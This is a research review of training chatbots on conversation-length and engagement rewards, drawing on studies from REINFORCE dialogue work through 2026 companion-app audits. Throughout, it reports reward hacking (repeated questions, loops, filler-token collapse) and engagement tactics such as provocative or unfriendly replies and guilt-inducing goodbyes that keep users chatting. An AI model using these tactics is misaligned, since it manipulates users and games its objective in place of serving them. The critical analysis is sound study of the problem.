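This chatbot writes a reply in two steps, first drawing a vector that represents the whole reply and then choosing the words. The researchers compared two ways of learning from these rewards. Plain REINFORCE adjusted the probability of each word, while their hierarchical method adjusted both steps, so a reward could directly change what kind of reply the chatbot gave.

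One hundred crowdworkers then chatted with the finished versions for at least three turns, and longer if they wished. They rated quality, fluency, diversity and relevance to their own messages from 1 to 7 each, for a total of 4 to 28. One study covered chatbots trained on a single reward, and another covered those trained on all five.

| Reward | Method | Total rating | Average chat length |
|---|---|---|---|
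| Questions only | REINFORCE | 9.80 | 12.98 |
| Questions only | Hierarchical | 14.14 | 11.68 |
| Repetition penalty only | REINFORCE | 11.92 | 11.52 |
| Repetition penalty only | Hierarchical | 13.12 | 10.66 |
| All five | REINFORCE | 13.84 | 11.60 |
| All five | Hierarchical | 14.49 | 12.84 |
| None | Supervised training | 14.27 | 10.94 |

A chatbot trained using REINFORCE with the question reward alone quickly learned to ask a single question over and over, because every reply with a question word and a question mark earned the reward. The fixed partner didn't prevent this, since it answered every time and never objected to the repeated question. Such a partner keeps a chatbot's language understandable, but that doesn't rule out repetition, because a repeated question is still understandable.

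The hierarchical version scored lower on the question reward, but people rated it much higher. In one published example, it still nearly repeats itself, asking "what do you do for fun?" and then "what do you like to do in your life?" Repetition can also happen without reinforcement learning. A Transformer model trained only with supervised learning asked a user "what kind of stuff do you listen to?" in two consecutive turns.

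The researchers argue that combining rewards makes them harder to exploit, because some of them conflict. The appendix lists a weight of 0.5 for repetition and 0.25 for questions in the combined reward, so the penalty for repeating a question usually outweighs the reward for asking it if the two rewards vary by similar amounts. REINFORCE did much better with all five rewards than with the question reward alone, but people still rated it below the supervised chatbot. The hierarchical version scored 0.22 points higher than the supervised one, too small a difference to show a real improvement with this many raters.

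The researchers took the hierarchical version's longer chats as a sign that users were more interested. Their figures make this doubtful, since the chatbot that kept asking one question had the lowest rating and the longest chats in either study. Among the other nine chatbots trained on a single reward, chat length and rating were almost uncorrelated (about −0.1).

### The KL penalty

A KL penalty restricts the policy more directly, by making it costly to give words different probabilities from those of a reference model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used the supervised chatbot as the reference. Leaving out discounting, their policy $\pi$ maximizes

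$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \frac{r(s_t,a_t)}{c} + \log p(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Each action $a_t$ is one token, and $p$ is the probability that the supervised chatbot gives it. The term $\log p$ penalizes tokens that the supervised chatbot finds unlikely. The term $-\log \pi$ rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many tokens instead of always choosing the same one. The constant $c$, set to 2, controls the weight of the reward relative to the penalty.

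For a single choice, the best policy under this formula is proportional to $p \cdot e^{r/c}$. If the supervised chatbot considers two tokens equally likely and one earns 1 more in reward, the policy should choose that token about 1.65 times as often as the other. Without the penalty, the policy should always choose the token with the higher reward. A large enough reward can still override the supervised chatbot. If the difference is 10, the policy should choose the higher-reward token 148 times as often as the other.

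Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on recorded conversations with people instead of self-play. They had over 40 different chatbots talk to people online, collected 14,232 pairs of a user message and a reply, and trained new chatbots on this fixed set using Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible action. These estimates can be far too high for actions that are rare in the data, and the chatbot can't correct them by trying the actions during training. The KL penalty helps limit this problem by keeping the policy close to language that the supervised chatbot already produces.

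Conversation length was one of seven rewards and had a weight of 0.12. In a conversation of $N$ turns, utterance $n$ received $\gamma^{N-n}N$. If $\gamma$ is the paper's discount of 0.5, the next-to-last utterance of a 20-turn conversation receives 10, the one before it receives 5, and utterance 10 receives about 0.02. Almost all the credit for a long conversation therefore goes to the replies just before the user left, which may not be the ones that kept the user talking.

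Without the KL penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and used the maximum of 30 tokens in every reply, although none of the seven rewards was given directly for long replies. Its language was barely coherent, with questions such as "where did you say to me?" In the printed conversation, its third reply to the user repeats the beginning of its first almost word for word. With the penalty, the chatbot wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite.

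People preferred the versions with the penalty. Jaques and colleagues recruited 90 crowdworkers to rate the chatbots on five seven-point scales. The same Q-learning method scored a total of 11.91 without the penalty and 13.98 with it, and the rating for diversity rose from 2.20 to 3.42. The trained chatbots elicited more of the user reactions that the reward measured, but they didn't get better quality ratings than the supervised chatbot they started from. The penalty seems to have prevented most of the damage that training on these rewards would otherwise have done.

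Jaques and colleagues also trained one chatbot with conversation length as its only reward, keeping the penalty. Its total rating was 13.57, the fifth highest among eight chatbots trained on single rewards. Their ratings ranged from 12.43 for similarity in meaning to 15.40 for positive sentiment. They didn't train a length-only chatbot without the penalty, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the penalty prevents the loops that a length reward might encourage.

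A KL penalty may not prevent every repetitive loop. When a sentence has already appeared several times, a language model gives further copies a much higher probability, so the penalty for repeating it becomes very small. Suppose a policy repeats a ten-token sentence with certainty. If the supervised chatbot gives each token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 6.9, and at $c = 2$ a reward of about 14 is needed to offset it. If repetition has raised each probability to 0.99, the penalty is only 0.1, and a reward of 0.2 is enough. A KL penalty can therefore discourage a policy from starting an unlikely loop, but it does little to stop one that the supervised chatbot would continue anyway.

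### Tests with newer language models

The closest recent test in dialogue is *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In its game, crewmates discuss which of them is an imposter. When the researchers gave too little weight to the constraint that kept the models' language natural, the models produced random tokens after only a few rounds of training and stopped improving.

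A second failure appeared when all the crewmates learned at the same time. They sometimes settled on printing blank lines instead of speaking. This won almost every game in the first round of self-play, but it would fail if the imposter knew about it or if one crewmate didn't follow it. Much as with conversations that never end, the models learned a habit that worked only because every teammate had learned it too.

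Other tests of KL penalties come from tasks with a checkable answer. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained to write and revise code for graphics processors over several rounds, which began to produce repetitive nonsense during training. The researchers tried a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, but the reward stopped rising. They had more success with strict limits on the size of each weight update. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several projects that train models to reason without a KL penalty, and others that keep it and also report large improvements. One project found that the penalty significantly restricted how much the models' responses grew in length.

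These results don't transfer easily to small talk, because it has no test of success like the one for code. Code that doesn't run earns no reward, however strange the model's language has become.

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares two training methods that use a frozen earlier version of the model. In one, the model writes its answers together with the frozen version, and the two share the reward. In the other, the model writes alone, and a KL penalty discourages it from departing from the frozen version. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty did not improve accuracy when the two models handed work to each other. With 0.1, the trained model's answers were the most predictable to the frozen version of any in the comparison, but accuracy after a handoff was the lowest, and the model's accuracy working alone fell by more than five percentage points. Evidently,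 a model can resemble its partner word by word without working well with it. This was not dialogue training, but a chatbot could fail in the same way by writing likely sentences that give the other speaker nothing to respond to.

Researchers still disagree on whether the training partner should be fixed. *MIMESIS* (2026) first trains a user simulator, then freezes it while the chatbot learns, and excludes the simulated user's words from the chatbot's updates. *IB-RL* (2026) instead lets two separate models with conflicting goals learn from each other, because using a fixed simulator doesn't settle how the training partner should develop. *IB-RL* also emphasizes testing the trained models with partners other than each other, a test in which the negotiating chatbots of 2017 lost much of their advantage.

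### Self-play with other goals

None of this separates the effects of self-play from those of a length reward. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, come closer, because they changed the goal of the negotiation game from *Deal or No Deal?* and kept most of the training the same. If the players' own item scores are $X$ and $Y$, the first player's reward is

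$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y$$

and the second player's is $Y + \lambda X$. With $\lambda = 1$, both want the highest joint score and the game is cooperative. With $\lambda = 0$, each cares only about its own items, as in the original game, which Liao and colleagues call semi-competitive. With $\lambda = -1$, one player's gain is the other's loss.

Liao and colleagues had two copies of GPT-3.5 play 500 games per round. They kept the dialogues with above-average scores, trained the model on them, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. In the main experiments they used no human negotiations, no fixed partner and no KL penalty.

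Over the rounds, dialogues became much longer in the cooperative game and shorter in the semi-competitive one. Length was not part of the reward in either game. If self-play alone lengthened conversations, they should have grown in both games. Liao and colleagues suggest that cooperative players gain from sharing all their information, including the exact value of each item. Semi-competitive players who argued for too long often failed to agree and scored zero, so training discarded those dialogues.

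Long messages sometimes caused deals to fail, even in the cooperative game, because people didn't read them to the end. The model reached a deal with its own copy in 91.0% of cooperative games after training, but with people in only 64.0%.

The model's language stayed coherent, though, even without restrictions. In the semi-competitive game, its average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 with its copy and from 0.8 to 4.9 with people. In the cooperative game, it rose from 0.7 to 12.1 with its copy and from 4.6 to 11.6 with people. The share of messages with invented items, false values or broken agreements fell from 27% to 6% and from 24% to 4%. Liao and colleagues think that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself, or that better language models are less prone to such drift.

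In the strictly competitive game, the meaning of the model's proposals drifted while its language stayed normal. The model learned to submit the items that the other player should receive instead of its own. Two copies that both did this reached valid deals, but in early tests with people, about 95% of games ended without one. A KL penalty on wording might not help much here, because each proposal still looks normal.

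### Loops in a booking system

Loops also arise without self-play. Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues studied a system that helps a simulated user find and book places such as restaurants (*Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?*, 2023). They call a conversation a loop dialog if the system takes the same action twice in the same state. The state records the last actions of both sides, what the user wants, and the number of matching database entries. In their example, the user keeps asking for details about a restaurant and the system keeps answering "Would you like to try abc restaurant?"

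The system learned its reward from human dialogues. In the original method, one model gives high scores to actions that experts take and low scores to actions that the policy takes. If the policy starts to loop, the looping actions become more common than in the expert data, so their scores fall. Shimoyama and colleagues removed the part that lowers scores for the policy's actions. The model then gave similar, high positive scores to everything in the expert data, which in effect rewarded the system for every additional turn. With a constant reward of 1 per turn and a discount of 0.99, a loop that runs to their limit of 40 turns would return about 33, while a booking completed in 10 turns would return 9.6.

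They trained each version five times and tested it on 1,000 conversations after each of 50 training rounds. Loops became more common and conversations grew longer during training without the second half of the rule, whereas loop frequency and conversation length both declined with it. This is much better evidence that a reward can cause loops than a few transcripts from a finished chatbot, because they tracked the same system through training under two rewards. The reward created the same incentive to continue as a length reward, though it was not explicitly for length.

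The original method developed another fault after about ten rounds. The system increasingly told the user that it had nothing to offer, which made the simulator end the conversation immediately, and fewer bookings succeeded. Shimoyama and colleagues then built a simpler reward that was positive for ordinary actions but gave −30,000 for any repeated combination of state and action. Loops became less common, conversations became shorter, and the success rate was higher than with the original method. A reward for each turn was therefore not harmful in itself once the penalty for repetition far exceeded the reward available from extra turns.

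Such a penalty is easy to apply in a booking system, because its states are short structured records that a program can compare exactly, however long the loop is, but small talk has no such records.

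## Length as a signal from real users

An alternative to self-play is to measure conversation length with real users, who notice repetition in small talk on their own and can leave. A person asked for their name a third time will probably stop answering, which ends the loop. Jaques and colleagues included length with real users among seven rewards, but other researchers have relied much more heavily on it or on closely related signals.

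### Ranking replies for the Alexa Prize

Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018), in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, argued that conversation length can replace user ratings. They worked on Alana, a 2017 Alexa Prize finalist that uses a ranker to choose among replies proposed by several bots. After a conversation, users could rate from 1 to 5 how much they would like to speak with Alana again, but more than half of the conversations ended without a rating. Length is available for every conversation and costs nothing to collect.

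One ranker was trained on ratings and another on length. Each reply was labeled with the rating or length of its whole conversation, on the assumption that most replies in a good conversation are good. The length ranker used replies from long conversations as positive examples and replies from short ones as negative examples.

The rankers were tested on 24,982 replies that users had answered with explicit feedback such as "that was interesting". Each reply was paired with a random one from elsewhere in the data, and the ranker had to pick the one the user had liked.

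| Ranker | Training examples | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written formula | None | 47.8% |
| Trained on ratings | 500,000 | 84.7% |
| Trained on length | 500,000 | 82.4% |
| Trained on length | Up to 1,000,000 | 87% |

The hand-written formula, which included the measures of coherence, information flow and dullness that Li and colleagues had used as rewards, did no better than chance. With equal amounts of data, ratings worked slightly better than length, but length worked better overall because it was available for about twice as many conversations.

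The test was fairly easy, though. A random reply usually has nothing to do with the conversation, so a ranker can do well just by recognising relevance. The test also used recorded conversations, so it doesn't show that the length ranker would have made any conversation longer.

Shalyminov and colleagues also measured how closely length tracks satisfaction. The correlation between a conversation's length and its rating was only 0.11, so length accounts for about 1% of the variation in ratings. They found the correlation of 0.67 between length and positive feedback more promising. But they counted the turns that contained positive feedback, and a longer conversation has more turns for both praise and complaints. Length also had a correlation of 0.49 with negative feedback.

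Real users don't always leave when a conversation becomes repetitive, either. Shalyminov and colleagues mention in a footnote that some extremely long conversations came from users repeating themselves. Before using length as a training signal, they removed the longest 5% of conversations, along with those of fewer than three turns, which were often accidental.

### Longer conversations and returning users

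Shalyminov and colleagues had no live test of training for length, but the app Chai later provided one. Its users chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments that Chai Research, the company behind the app, ran on its own customers. The company has a commercial interest in long conversations because users who don't pay are limited to 70 messages a day, and more of them reach that limit when they talk for longer.

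At each turn, the chatbot writes four candidate replies, a smaller model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The scoring model learned from millions of earlier replies, which a program had labelled according to what the user did next. In the simplest version, a reply counts as engaging if the user answers it. With 12 million training examples, this version made conversations 51% longer than without a scoring model.

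Irvine and colleagues also followed new users for 30 days under three versions of the label. One version used the app's button for requesting a different reply, which users press when they don't like the one they got. The table compares each version with the same chatbot without a scoring model.

| A reply counts as good if the user | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
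| continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| doesn't request a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Retention was lowest with the label that lengthened conversations the most. The first two versions in the last column differ by 12.6 percentage points, or about two standard errors if the paper's margins are standard errors. The paper's abstract says that conversations up to 70% longer translate into over 30% more retention, but the version with that retention gain in the 30-day test lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

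The average length is also easily distorted. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on Chai had ten messages or fewer, while 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few huge conversations can dominate the average, so Irvine and colleagues excluded every conversation with more than 100 messages. A conversation that grows from 90 messages to 110 is then excluded, which lowers the average. Length also depends on the speed of the replies as well as their content, since one second of added delay shortened conversations by 3%. Parts of the paper are unfinished, with "X%" in place of some results.

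*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) describes a similar conflict between session length and return visits among users of the chatbot Zo. The 10% of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions than other users, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones. This doesn't show that long sessions drive people away, because users with few sessions would be overrepresented in the first group even if session length had no effect on whether people return. An average over one or two sessions varies much more than an average over fifty.

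### Replies that get an answer

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, examined the content of the replies that their scoring models favoured, which Irvine and colleagues had not done. Their data came from BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, and contained 3.1 million of its utterances and as many from its users.

They trained a separate classifier for each of several signals in the user's next message. One predicted whether there would be a next message, the same as Chai's simplest label. Others predicted whether the message would have at least 5 or 20 words, or whether it would sound joyful and have at least 5 words. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate replies to a recorded conversation, and a classifier picked the one it scored highest. As on Chai, the chatbot's weights didn't change.

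Five crowdworkers compared each chosen reply with BlenderBot's ordinary reply, the baseline. The win rate in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 labelled the behaviours in the other columns.

| Replies chosen for | Win rate | Seeks information | Off-topic | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | n/a | 32.5% | 11.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
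| Highest probability | +3.0 | 43.0% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Any answer | −1.0 | 47.5% | 16.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Answer of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 46.0% | 15.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Answer of 5 words or more | +5.0 | 56.0% | 13.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Joyful answer of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 49.0% | 12.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies likely to get any answer made them more controversial and unfriendly, and judges liked them no better than the baseline. Choosing replies likely to get long answers produced the best win rate and left controversy unchanged, but unfriendliness rose just as much. Choosing replies likely to get joyful answers halved controversy and still gained 9.5 points.

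Pang and colleagues suggest that the controversial replies may provoke users into responding one more time, and that the unfriendly ones may antagonize users so much that they answer back. They didn't show the new replies to live users, so they couldn't check whether people answered the provocative ones more often.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. With 200 replies per version, the increase in controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% is just under two standard errors, and the increase in unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5% is about one. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference between the signals, because choosing for any answer produced almost three times as many controversial replies as choosing for joyful answers, a gap of more than four standard errors.

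GPT-3.5 matched the researchers' own labels over 90% of the time, but an error rate of several percent is large when the behaviours occur in 9% of replies. If the errors affect all versions equally, the comparisons between versions still hold, although the exact percentages may be wrong.

Picking the candidate with the highest probability is a useful control because it also chooses from 20 candidates but uses no information about users. It increased information seeking from 32.5% to 43%, so most of the additional questions under the any-answer signal may come from picking among candidates in general. Controversy and unfriendliness fell slightly in this control, so picking among candidates doesn't explain why they rose.

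The abstract attributes the controversial and unfriendly replies to optimizing for conversation length, but none of the classifiers in the table predicts the length of a conversation. Pang and colleagues tried to predict whether a user would send at least 2, 3, 5 or 10 more messages, and the best accuracy was 58.7%. Accuracy for predicting the total number of words in all future messages was 59.5%. They considered both accuracies too low to be useful and dropped the two signals. The result for conversation length is therefore based only on whether the user answers once and how long that answer is.

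Whether a user answers a single reply can be a poor predictor of conversation length. Suppose a user answers each ordinary reply with probability 0.9. The user then sends 9 more messages on average, because the expected number is $q/(1-q)$ for an answer probability of $q$. Now suppose an insult gets an answer with probability 0.98 but lowers the probability to 0.5 for every reply after it. The user sends only about 2 more messages on average, yet the any-answer signal scores the insult higher. A classifier that could predict the length of the remaining conversation would avoid this mistake, but Pang and colleagues' failed attempts suggest that a single reply is a weak predictor of how many messages will follow.

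### From loops to provocation

Unlike a self-play partner, a person can stop answering, and repetition gives them a reason to. An insult, a controversial claim or a slightly irrelevant question, however, may get one more message from them. When Pang and colleagues selected chatbot replies for drawing user answers of at least five words, the share of replies that were off-topic and sought information rose from 3% to 8%. They think the chatbot might be asking such questions to keep the user engaged.

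Loops and provocations can both lengthen a conversation without improving it. A program can detect loops by comparing utterances, but an insult can be new, relevant and fluent, so detecting it requires judging its content or the user's reaction.

Pang and colleagues' experiment couldn't have revealed a loop, because they rated single replies and didn't continue the conversations. The main argument that real users prevent loops is that they can leave the conversation.

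There is better evidence that provocation keeps people chatting, at least briefly. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had 1,161 people chat with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six prepared messages, and participants could leave or keep chatting. After a polite farewell, they sent an average of 0.23 further messages. After "\*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave\* 'No, you're not going,'" they sent 1.59. The most effective message was a promise to say one more thing, after which people sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16.

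Curiosity explained much of the effect of that promise. Anger helped explain the additional messages after all five manipulative replies, but it didn't make people stay longer, which fits short retorts better than lasting interest. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them people restated their wish to leave. An evaluation that counts messages would have scored all of these conversations as more engaging.

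A signal from real users can also produce loops if it doesn't depend on keeping them interested. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions. Users tend to give these at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly optimized version, which also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one conversation, a user sent gibberish twice and then "ok", and the chatbot answered "Bye!" all three times.

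This is almost the opposite of what a length reward encourages, but the result looks like the endless "See you later" of 2016. It also happened only when the user kept typing after the goodbye, which some real users do.

### Delayed goodbyes and developers' statements

Companion apps already use messages like those in the goodbye experiment. De Freitas and colleagues held short conversations with six popular apps, using GPT-4o to write the user's side, and sent each app 200 goodbyes. They classified 37.4% of the answers from five of the apps as manipulative, for example because they made the user feel guilty for leaving or ignored the goodbye. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, produced no manipulative answers. The audit doesn't show what the apps were trained for, and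 De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimizing the model, the developers' instructions to it or side effects of fine-tuning. Chai is a reason for caution about inferring an app's training from its rate, because it had the lowest rate of the five although its developers had published a method for prolonging conversations. It may no longer have used that method in 2025.

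Instagram co-founder Kevin Systrom similarly inferred that AI companies in general deliberately make chatbots end answers with a question to increase engagement, according to NDTV's *Instagram Co-Founder Slams AI Companies For 'Juicing Engagement' Through Chatbots* (2025). OpenAI replied that its model may ask because it lacks the information for a good answer. The questions alone don't show whether companies are trying to increase engagement, since Pang and colleagues got more of them just by choosing the most probable of 20 replies.

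Developers' own statements are more direct evidence, though they are hard to verify. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cares more about whether users accomplish what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It said it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. This describes how OpenAI measures the product's success but doesn't specify the rewards used in training.

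OpenAI measures time spent on ChatGPT. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* covers the company's first report on teenage users, which presents short use as a good sign. In nearly half of the conversations where ChatGPT reminded teenagers to take a break, they took one or ended the chat within five minutes. The article gives no figure for similar conversations without a reminder, so it's unclear how many would have ended anyway.

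Meta has been much more explicit about engagement. In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), its researchers describe 15 versions of the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and say these are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". One of their classifiers predicts whether the user will send another message within ten minutes, which is close to Chai's simplest label. They used it and a predictor of thumbs-up reactions to select replies for further training. The main reward came from a model of annotators' preferences, and the researchers call using user signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

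In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions deployed after launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on Meta's measure of its depth. Each version changed many things at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of predicting whether users continue. The annotators also had to flag "templated" replies, which reuse the same pattern or phrase. Nie and colleagues name these as one of the two failures they saw most often, so the product still gave repetitive replies even with real users.

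Slingshot AI, which develops the mental health chatbot Ash, also trains for return visits, but combines this signal with signs of how the user is doing. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026), its researchers tested different combinations on 1,500 simulated conversations before trying a version on real users. Choosing replies only to lengthen the user's messages added about 3 words per message, but raised the share of messages showing distress by 2.4 percentage points and lowered predicted retention by 1.1. By contrast, choosing replies to get long answers had won the most comparisons in Pang and colleagues' experiment. In a mental health app, a long message may come from someone going over the same worries again.

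Zhu and colleagues report that the version they released improved retention in a live test. One of the training methods they tried reached high predicted retention in simulation, but when the researchers read the conversations, they found that the chatbot's replies had collapsed into repeating a filler token. The simulated users wrote shorter messages and complained more, yet the model that predicted whether they would return still scored the chatbot well.

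## Peng and colleagues (2026): a simulated user that can end the conversation

Real users can leave a boring conversation, but training takes far more conversations than developers can ask people to have. In *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead used a simulated user that could also leave. They trained a language model on chats from an online game to predict when a player would leave, then rewarded a chatbot for keeping this simulated player in the conversation.

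The researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology company Tencent. They describe "meaningless repetitive queries", forced retention and directive replies as reward hacking, because these tactics prolong a conversation without improving it. Xu, Wu and Wu used hand-written stopping rules to guard against repetition. Peng and colleagues instead end a conversation when the simulated player wants to leave, or after ten exchanges.

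### Learning when players leave

Peng and colleagues collected 3.4 million conversations between 250,000 players and the game's characters, and used them to fine-tune Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. Each of the million training examples contained two chats by one player, which showed the model that player's style, and a third chat for it to imitate. The model had to begin every message with either "Continue" or "Terminate".

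A player can leave for reasons that no repetition rule covers. In one printed conversation, a chatbot claims to have written down the address of the player's office. The simulated player's termination score rises from 0.45 to 0.82, and the player asks where the office is. The chatbot has no answer and the player leaves, although none of the chatbot's replies repeated an earlier one.

Peng and colleagues checked the simulator by comparing the lengths of its conversations with those of real players in the same contexts. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.46, so the simulator tended to stay longest where real players left early. After fine-tuning, it was 0.74, so the simulated lengths account for about 55% of the variation in the real ones. This is a good result, since players presumably also leave for reasons outside the conversation, such as the start of a match.

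A correlation over whole conversations can't show whether the simulator reacts correctly to unusual replies. The game characters in the data probably didn't use many of the tactics a chatbot might discover during training. Peng and colleagues also tested their chatbots on two other conversation datasets, the Chinese LCCC and the English DailyDialog. They didn't fine-tune the simulator on either dataset or report its correlation there.

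### The reward for a player who stays

After each reply, the simulator assigns a probability $P_i$ to "Terminate". Peng and colleagues turn it into a termination score $p_i$ and a reward $r_i$:

$$p_i = \min(2\alpha P_i,\ 1), \qquad r_i = 1 - p_i$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a probability of 0.3 gives a score of 0.6 and a reward of 0.4. At a probability of 0.5 or more, the reward is 0 and the conversation ends. The simulator's input also includes its earlier termination scores, so later scores can reflect how close the player already was to leaving.

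The factor $\alpha$ makes the simulated player stricter during training. It starts at 1 and rises by 0.02 every ten steps, to 1.2 at step 100. By then, a probability of 0.3 gives a reward of only 0.28, and the player leaves at a probability of about 0.42. Only the chatbot learns, although Peng and colleagues call this a game between two agents. The simulator's weights stay fixed, and $\alpha$ rises on a schedule that doesn't depend on how well the chatbot is doing.

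Peng and colleagues compare finished chatbots by adding up the rewards over each conversation. No reward is negative, so the total can only grow as the conversation continues, as with any positive reward per turn. Five exchanges with a termination score of 0.2 each give a total reward of 4, while ten exchanges with a score of 0.5 each give 5. The second conversation gets the higher total even though its player is constantly close to leaving.

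Training uses a different reward, which stays between 0 and 1 however long the conversation is. It still favors replies that keep the player talking, because a conversation that has ended earns 0. But adding exchanges can't increase the reward without limit, as it could in the 2018 system.

### Eight replies and a small tree

The training method builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The chatbot writes a group of eight replies to the same conversation and gets a reward for each. The advantage of a reply is

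$$\hat{A} = \frac{r' - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r'$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. As in REINFORCE, replies that beat the average become more likely, with the group mean in place of the estimate $b$. Training also includes a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01.

Peng and colleagues describe plain GRPO as basing the reward for a reply only on the player's immediate reaction. A joke that gets a laugh can therefore earn a higher reward than a question that would have led to a better conversation. The chatbot could also write eight replies at every later step to reveal what each reply leads to, but a full tree of ten exchanges would have over a billion branches.

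Peng and colleagues therefore look ahead a limited distance and follow only two replies at each step. By their formula, they look five exchanges ahead at the start, four ahead in the next few exchanges, and only one ahead in the ninth. The reward for a reply combines its immediate reward with the average reward at the ends of these branches:

$$r' = 0.3\,r_{\text{now}} + 0.7\,\bar{r}_{\text{ends}}$$

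Their printed example starts with a player who wishes the world would blow up tomorrow. One chatbot jokes about watching the fireworks together, and the termination score is 0.14. Another asks whether something awful happened, and the score is 0.22. The immediate rewards are therefore 0.86 for the joke and 0.78 for the question. Now suppose that the chatbot looks two exchanges ahead, so each reply has four branches:

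| Reply | Immediate reward | Rewards at the ends of the branches | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 0.86 | 0.5, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.40 |
| Question | 0.78 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.69 |

If the group contains only these two replies, plain GRPO gives the joke an advantage of +1 and the question −1, while looking ahead reverses the signs. After scoring a group, the algorithm picks one of the replies at random, continues the conversation from there and repeats the procedure. A training step takes 39.4 seconds, compared with 24.2 for plain GRPO and 144.6 for a full tree of only four exchanges.

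The advantage formula cancels much of the effect of the growing strictness. If $\alpha$ rises from 1 to 1.2 and no termination score reaches 1, the differences between the rewards and their standard deviation both grow by 20%, so the advantages stay the same. Greater strictness can therefore change training only by ending some conversations earlier or through the termination scores that the simulator reads.

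### Longer conversations with the simulated player

Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, showed the clearest improvement of the chatbots. The last column of the table shows the summed reward divided by the average length.

| Training of Qwen2.5-14B | Average exchanges | Summed reward | Reward per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 3.91 | 2.52 | 0.64 |
| Plain GRPO | 4.11 | 2.56 | 0.62 |
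| Full tree of four exchanges | 4.20 | 2.61 | 0.62 |
| Full method | 5.23 | 3.12 | 0.60 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives 1.91 and 2.36 for the first and last summed rewards, but the increase is about 24% either way.

The full method made conversations 34% longer, so the summed reward grew more slowly than the length. On average, the simulated player was slightly closer to leaving at each exchange than before reinforcement learning. The total reward therefore rose because there were more exchanges, not because the player was more willing to continue. The lower average willingness isn't necessarily a fault, because a longer conversation contains more late exchanges, when a player may be running out of things to say.

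Peng and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time. The last addition, averaging the rewards at the ends of the branches, lengthened conversations by 0.70 exchanges, from 4.53 to 5.23, but raised the summed reward by only 0.10, from 3.02 to 3.12.

The appendix repeats the experiment with three models on three collections of conversations, and this large gain in length also appears in only one of the nine combinations. In the other eight, the same addition lengthened conversations by only 0.02 to 0.06 exchanges. Peng and colleagues averaged their results over three runs but don't report how much the runs differed, so the jump to 5.23 could be partly luck. If the gain had been 0.04, the full method would have reached 4.57 exchanges, 17% more than with no reinforcement learning.

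### Five people and an average that includes length

Five experts then held 20 conversations with each of four chatbots, without knowing which was which, and rated them on scales from 1 to 4. The last column is the average of the four ratings alone.

| Chatbot | Fluency | Consistency | Diversity | Engagingness | Exchanges | Reported average | Average without length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
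| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.10 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 2.56 | 3.52 | 3.01 | 2.89 |
| Supervised training only | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.92 | 2.79 | 4.53 | 3.24 | 2.92 |
| Plain GRPO | 3.00 | 3.01 | 2.90 | 2.72 | 4.60 | 3.25 | 2.91 |
| Full method | 3.00 | 3.08 | 3.01 | 2.77 | 4.95 | 3.36 | 2.97 |

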